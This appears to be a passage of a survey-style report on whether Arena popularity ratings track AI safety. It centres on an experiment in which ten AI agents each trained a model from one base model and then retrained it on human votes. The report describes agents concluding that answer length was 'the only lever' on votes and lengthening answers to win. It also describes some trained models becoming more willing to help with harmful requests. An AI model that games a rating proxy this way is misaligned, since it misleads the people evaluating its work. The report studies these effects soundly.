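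Phare's later result also calls for caution, because release date may explain part of the correlation of 0.55 between Arena rating and safety. Release date accounted for 27% of the variation in overall safety, nearly as much as Arena rating did. Newer models tend to have higher ratings, and their developers have had more time to improve safety training. If release date and rating had a correlation of 0.8, an invented figure, the correlation between rating and safety would fall to 0.26 among models of the same age.

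Which correlation matters depends on the decision. Someone choosing between existing models can reasonably use the ordinary correlation between Arena rank and safety scores, because the reason a model is safer doesn't affect their choice. A developer deciding whether to tune a model for more votes needs to know how that tuning would affect safety, and differences in general ability between models could easily obscure the effect.

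Partial correlations adjust for ability imperfectly. Capability scores don't fully capture ability, so some of its influence remains. The adjustment can also remove too much, because tuning for preferences may improve both a model's abilities and its safety.

### Small differences at the top

Correlations also tend to be weaker among models with similar ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Arena ratings between 1481 and 1503 for the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI in March 2026. That 22-point gap gives the highest-rated model an expected win share of about 53% against the lowest-rated of the four.

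Suppose rating and safety have a correlation of 0.5 across all models. In a group whose ratings are a quarter as spread out, the correlation would be about 0.14 if the relationship were otherwise the same. A rating could therefore help separate strong models from weak ones and still be of little use for choosing between the leaders.

Stanford HAI found that developers of leading models rarely report results on benchmarks of responsible behavior, so developers' own safety scores don't fill this gap. It also found that improving one aspect of responsible behavior can make another worse, so an overall safety score may hide a loss that matters to a particular user. Outside testers can measure each aspect separately, but they need models with more similar abilities, such as a set trained from the same base model, to find out whether popularity is related to safety apart from ability.

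## Ten models trained by AI agents and rated by people in 2026

In RSI Arena, an experiment from October 2026, Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each turn the same base model into a chat assistant. They then collected people's votes, judge-model scores and safety scores for all ten models. One judge-scored chat benchmark ranked the models almost exactly as people did, but neither ranking was a useful guide to how much the models helped with harmful requests.

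The agents then received the votes and had three more days to improve their models. Eight of the ten models became more popular relative to a fixed reference. Compliance with harmful requests fell in several models and rose sharply in one, whose agent had not trained it on the votes.

### The agents' task and the voters

RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help develop more capable AI systems. The agents ran on ten leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.7, MiniMax M3.1 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each agent started from the same 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, which could continue a text but had not been trained to end an answer. Each agent chose its own data, wrote its own training code and decided which version to submit. This section names each trained model after the model its agent ran on, so the "Grok-trained model" is the one that Grok 4.7 built.

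The instructions told the agents to train "the strongest model you can" and promised a bonus for good results on hidden tests and with human evaluators. The instructions banned cheating, such as training on test questions, but did not mention safety.

In Stage 1, each agent had six days and up to 1,000 hours of GPU time. All ten first trained their models to imitate answers from public datasets, and six then used preference tuning. In Stage 2, each agent received between 213 and 276 comparisons, all those involving its own model, with both answers and the vote for each. Nobody told the agents what voters seemed to like.

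People voted online and at a research conference on language models, in much the same way as in the Arena. Huang and colleagues counted a vote only if the person had had time to read both answers, and they excluded browsers whose votes mostly failed this check. They accepted 1,291 of 1,685 votes in Stage 1 and 1,319 of 1,444 in Stage 2. They also included some battles in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed this check 261 times out of 269.

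The ratings exclude battles with web search, which leaves 795 votes in Stage 1 and 1,096 in Stage 2, few by the Arena's standards. In Stage 1, the agents' models had margins of error of about 40 to 70 points.

The two stages had separate arenas, and only NVIDIA Instruct appeared in both. NVIDIA built this assistant from the same base model, and it ran with its reasoning mode off. Huang and colleagues measured each model's progress by the change in its distance from NVIDIA Instruct.

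### Judge models, voters and long answers

WildBench was the benchmark that best matched people's votes in Stage 1. It uses a judge model to grade answers to 1,022 requests from real users. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.95, compared with 0.85 for Arena-Hard. With ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance.

Scores on competition mathematics tests didn't match the votes, with correlations of 0.10 and −0.30. The Muse-trained model had by far the best score on one of the tests but ranked eighth with voters. It reasoned at great length before answering, and in 8.6% of its arena answers the reasoning used up all the available space.

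These correlations use ratings without style control. With style-controlled ratings, the WildBench correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.88 instead of 0.95. The difference is small, but it is consistent with the idea that judge models and people agree partly because both score the same presentation highly.

The longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. The table shows the style coefficients from each stage, with 95% intervals.

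| Feature | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Interval, Stage 1 | Interval, Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.169 | 0.394 | −0.036 to 0.370 | 0.242 to 0.559 |
| List items | 0.294 | 0.222 | 0.118 to 0.485 | 0.065 to 0.366 |
| Headers | −0.007 | 0.117 | −0.190 to 0.174 | −0.016 to 0.252 |
| Bold text | 0.223 | −0.007 | 0.030 to 0.445 | −0.162 to 0.164 |

The combined effect of the four features hardly changed between the stages. Being one standard deviation ahead on all four multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.97 (e^0.679) in Stage 1 and by 2.07 in Stage 2. Voters seem to have lost interest in bold text and become much keener on length, but length and formatting tend to go together, and about 1,000 votes are too few to separate their effects reliably.

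Style control narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the agents' models from 365 points to 208. The DeepSeek-trained model, whose answers were very short, gained 91 points but stayed last. NVIDIA Instruct lost 88 points and the Astra-trained model lost 66, leaving them nearly tied at 1,094 and 1,095.

People may still prefer one model to another when the two are level after style control. In extra battles at the end of Stage 2, NVIDIA Instruct beat the Astra-trained model 39 times and lost 18. The two were again level in the style-controlled ratings for that stage, although those ratings exclude the extra battles that used web search.

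### Popularity and safety after Stage 1

Huang and colleagues ran four safety tests on every model.

- StrongREJECT consists of 313 harmful requests. A refusal scores zero, and other answers score more the more useful they are to someone who wants to do harm.
- FORTRESS measures the risk in answers to 500 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety. It also has 500 harmless prompts to measure over-refusal.
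- MASK measures whether a model stays honest under pressure to lie.
- BBQ is the test of social stereotypes that SOS-Bench also includes.

On StrongREJECT, where lower is safer, the base model scored 16.9 and NVIDIA Instruct scored 1.0. Three of the agents' models gave more harmful help than the base model: those trained by Gemini (43.6), Grok (34.4) and Muse (31.4). Yet voters ranked the Grok-trained model second of the ten after style control, and third without it.

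These three models refused harmful requests at rates similar to the base model's. The base model refused 61% of them, while the Gemini-, Grok- and Muse-trained models refused 54%, 63% and 64%. The main change was in the answers they did give, because training had turned a model that rambled into one that could explain things, including how to do harm. Dividing each model's score by the share of requests it didn't refuse gives an average of 43 points per answer for the base model and between 87 and 95 for the other three.

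The other seven models also became useful assistants, but six of them scored below 3 on StrongREJECT and the seventh scored 12.2. The choice of training data may explain much of the difference. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro each trained a model on more than 900,000 examples, mostly from Tulu 3, a public collection that includes refusals of harmful requests, and these models scored between 1.0 and 1.2. Gemini 3.8 Flash used only about 15,000 examples in its main round of imitation training, and Muse Spark 1.3 took only instruction-following examples from Tulu 3.

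If this explanation is right, several agents gave their models safety training without being asked to, by using a popular dataset. But nobody tested the explanation by changing only the data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also used Tulu 3 in a large mixture, and its model was the one that scored 12.2.

The agent running on Step 5 Preview included data specifically about safety. Its model scored a perfect 0.0 on StrongREJECT but refused 22.8% of FORTRESS's harmless prompts, compared with 2.4% for NVIDIA Instruct.

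The table gives rank correlations across the ten models, calculated from the published scores with style-controlled ratings. A positive correlation means that models ranked higher by voters, or by WildBench's judge model, tended to be safer or more honest.

| Safety test | Voters, Stage 1 | WildBench, Stage 1 | Voters, Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.03 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| FORTRESS | −0.55 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
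| MASK | −0.31 | −0.24 | 0.06 |
| BBQ | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.13 |

WildBench scores closely matched people's votes, but neither the scores nor the votes were related to StrongREJECT results. This is partly because people mostly asked for analysis, explanations, facts, advice and help with mathematics, so a model's willingness to assist with a crime would seldom have affected a vote.

Only the Stage 1 BBQ correlation is distinguishable from chance, and it nearly disappeared in Stage 2. The FORTRESS correlations are more consistent, and their direction is worrying. The Astra-trained model, which voters ranked first in both stages, had the highest FORTRESS risk in Stage 1, at 57.3, despite scoring 1.2 on StrongREJECT.

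Differences in ability may explain some of this. A model that can't answer a complicated prompt coherently poses little risk, which is why the base model had the lowest FORTRESS risk, 9.6. Better assistants can attract more votes and also give more usable answers when an adversarial prompt gets past their refusals. Starting from the same base model reduces differences in ability but doesn't remove them.

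Honesty scores have the same problem. The base model had the highest MASK score of all, 83.6, because it seldom answered coherently. Nine of the ten agent-trained models scored higher than NVIDIA Instruct on MASK, and all ten beat it on AA-Omniscience, which penalizes wrong answers, but some may have done so partly by giving fewer clear answers. Although NVIDIA Instruct was the voters' favorite without style control, these scores don't clearly show a conflict between popularity and honesty.

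### Changes after the agents received the votes

The table orders the models by how much their style-controlled ratings gained on NVIDIA Instruct between the two stages. Lower scores are safer on StrongREJECT and FORTRESS, and higher scores are better on MASK and BBQ.

| Trained by | Rating change | StrongREJECT | FORTRESS | MASK | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +172 | 12.2 → 1.2 | 32.4 → 38.0 | 71.6 → 69.7 | 74.6 → 77.7 |
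| Step 5 Preview | +98 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 17.9 → 17.2 | 70.9 → 69.7 | 71.4 → 72.5 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | +68 | 2.6 → 24.5 | 43.0 → 43.4 | 63.0 → 79.3 | 82.4 → 56.9 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | +60 | 31.4 → 24.3 | 36.2 → 40.6 | 60.3 → 64.4 | 86.8 → 86.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +45 | 43.6 → 36.2 | 53.2 → 51.4 | 68.8 → 67.7 | 77.1 → 77.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | +10 | 34.4 → 32.9 | 55.3 → 55.9 | 62.3 → 64.5 | 92.1 → 90.9 |
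| GLM-5.3 | +9 | 1.2 → 1.7 | 34.8 → 29.3 | 67.1 → 72.5 | 93.2 → 91.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +6 | 1.2 → 0.6 | 57.3 → 49.2 | 64.3 → 68.0 | 93.3 → 92.9 |
| Kimi K3 | −13 | 1.0 → 1.2 | 18.9 → 15.0 | 67.7 → 72.6 | 91.9 → 91.6 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | −14 | 1.2 → 0.3 | 23.1 → 33.0 | 72.2 → 70.1 | 84.7 → 56.5 |

The rank correlation between the change in rating and the improvement in safety is 0.26 for StrongREJECT, −0.27 for FORTRESS, −0.08 for MASK and 0.52 for BBQ. None of these is distinguishable from chance. In this experiment, knowing how much a model's rating had risen would not have helped predict whether it had become safer.

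The DeepSeek- and MiniMax-trained models both gained popularity, but their StrongREJECT scores moved in opposite directions. Both score changes are too large to be sampling error. With 313 requests, a score near 24.5 has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and the MiniMax-trained model's score rose by 21.9 points.

According to MiniMax M3.1 Flash's own report, it trained its model on the model's own answers to public chat prompts and math problems, not on the votes. The last round consisted entirely of math with checkable answers. The rise in harmful compliance therefore can't have come from training directly on votes, though the agent could still have read the comparisons and let them guide its choices.

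Ordinary training on harmless material is a plausible cause. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning two small models on GSM8K's grade-school math problems substantially weakened their safety, though less than training on harmful examples did. *DataShield* (2026) reports that harmless training data makes a model more inclined to comply with requests in general, even though the model can still recognize harmful ones. Nobody has checked whether this happened to the MiniMax-trained model.

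Further training doesn't always have this effect. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained four models first for safety and then for helpfulness. After the helpfulness training, 84% of the safety gains remained, though the researchers had expected to lose much of them. They tested whether agents cause harm while carrying out ordinary tasks, whereas StrongREJECT tests how a model responds to someone who wants to do harm.

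The other nine agents used the votes in training. Four trained their models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, four trained theirs to imitate the preferred answers, and GPT-6 Astra wrote its own corrected answers. None of the nine models' StrongREJECT scores rose by more than half a point. Among these models, the rank correlation between the change in rating and the improvement on StrongREJECT is 0.53, compared with 0.26 for all ten. The higher correlation could still be due to chance. There is no sign that training on votes made models more willing to help with plainly harmful requests. Five of the nine models had started at 1.2 or below, so they had almost no room to improve.

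DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced both the largest gain in popularity and the largest fall in StrongREJECT score. It repeated the winning answers from its model's comparisons 60 times in the training data and mixed them with a broad range of other material. It also gave the model a system prompt with an instruction never to refuse a harmless request. Harmful compliance fell from 12.2 to 1.2, although that instruction could have made the model less careful. The agent changed several things at once, so the broader data or the new prompt may be responsible for the fall.

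The DeepSeek-trained model looked safer on StrongREJECT, but its FORTRESS risk rose by 5.6 points. The rise may be because the model's typical answer had become about eight times as long, and a longer answer to an adversarial prompt can contain more usable detail.

### Formatting errors and an uncertain reference

Some of the changes in the table reflect how a model formatted its answers rather than what it would do for a user. After Stage 2, the scoring program could not find a choice in 1,877 of the MiniMax-trained model's 5,000 BBQ answers. If the program counted all of these as wrong, the model was right on about 91% of the rest, higher than its overall Stage 1 score of 82.4%. The 25.5-point drop in its score is therefore not evidence that it became more biased.

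The MiMo-trained model's similar loss looks more genuine, because the model named someone more than half the time when a question gave no basis for choosing one person over another. It also became 9.9 points riskier on FORTRESS. Its rating fell slightly too, so safety and popularity did not move in opposite directions for this model.

The rating changes are also uncertain because they all depend on NVIDIA Instruct. That model joined the first arena only on the third day, and its Stage 1 rating has a 95% interval from 990 to 1,200. With the errors from both stages combined, its change in rating has a standard error of about 60 points. If its Stage 1 rating was too high by chance, all ten models would appear to have gained afterwards. The median gain was only 28 points, so the finding that eight of ten models gained may be partly due to chance.

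This problem affects the 68-point gain of the MiniMax-trained model but not the rank correlations, since an error in the reference moves all ten models by the same amount. Measured against the average of its arena instead, the MiniMax-trained model went from 1,002 to 1,030. That 28-point gain has a standard error of about 30, so the model may not have become more popular. The DeepSeek-trained model gained 132 points by the same measure, with a standard error of about 42, so its improvement is real.

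### Agents that learned to write longer answers

The votes helped agents find incomplete answers, repetition and unnecessary refusals, and the agents changed their training to fix them. Agents also noticed what kind of answer tended to win. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes, then changed its system prompt and training answers to make its model write more. Another used a reward model to choose prompts and checkpoints, although by the agent's own measurement the reward model predicted votes no better than length did.

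The DeepSeek-trained model changed most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens in Stage 1 to 508 in Stage 2. More than a fifth of its Stage 1 answers were shorter than 150 characters. The model gained 305 points on NVIDIA Instruct without style control and 172 with it. This suggests that a good part of its improvement came from length and formatting, though answers of a sentence or two may well leave out things that people need.

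Across all ten models, the change in median answer length had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the change in rating without style control. With style-controlled ratings, the correlation was 0.61, just short of the threshold for statistical significance with ten models. Style control reduced the advantage of longer answers but may not have removed it.

There were exceptions. The Step-trained model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length. The Astra-trained model's median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305, but its style-controlled rating stayed level with NVIDIA Instruct's. The model trained by Kimi K3 gave longer answers than before, and its style-controlled rating fell.

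Huang and colleagues found no sign in the records that agents had tried to persuade voters or manipulate the arena. The rules allowed writing more, and the instructions asked for a better model without defining "better". In Stage 2, the median improvement on the capability benchmarks was only 2% of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA Instruct. Changes in capability showed little relationship to changes in human ratings, with a rank correlation of −0.19.

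### Missing comparisons

The experiment had no group of agents that received three more days of training without votes, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much came from the extra time. The closest comparison is the MiniMax-trained model, whose agent didn't train on the votes. That model still had the third-largest measured gain in rating. This is only one model and its gain is uncertain, but it is a reason not to credit the votes with all of the improvement in Stage 2.

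Some of the gains could also be regression to the mean. The three models with the lowest ratings in Stage 1 were all among the four that gained most. The lowest ratings often reflect some bad luck as well as real faults, and the bad luck is unlikely to recur.

Each agent trained its model only once per stage. A second attempt might have used different data and produced quite different safety scores, so the results are weak evidence of which agents are generally better at building safe assistants. With only ten models, the experiment would also usually fail to detect a moderate relationship, such as a true correlation of 0.4 between popularity and harmful compliance.

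RSI Arena collected people's preferences but not their safety judgments. A judge model, Mistral Medium 3.5, graded the StrongREJECT and FORTRESS answers. Huang and colleagues used GPT-6 Luna to grade the seven other benchmarks that needed a judge model, including MASK, but the service they accessed it through refused to grade some of the harmful answers. A program scored BBQ.

Human raters would probably confirm the large changes on StrongREJECT, since it's usually easy to tell a refusal from detailed instructions. FORTRESS is harder to grade, and the differences on it were smaller. The researchers have released the models from both stages, so others could have people judge which answers are dangerous.
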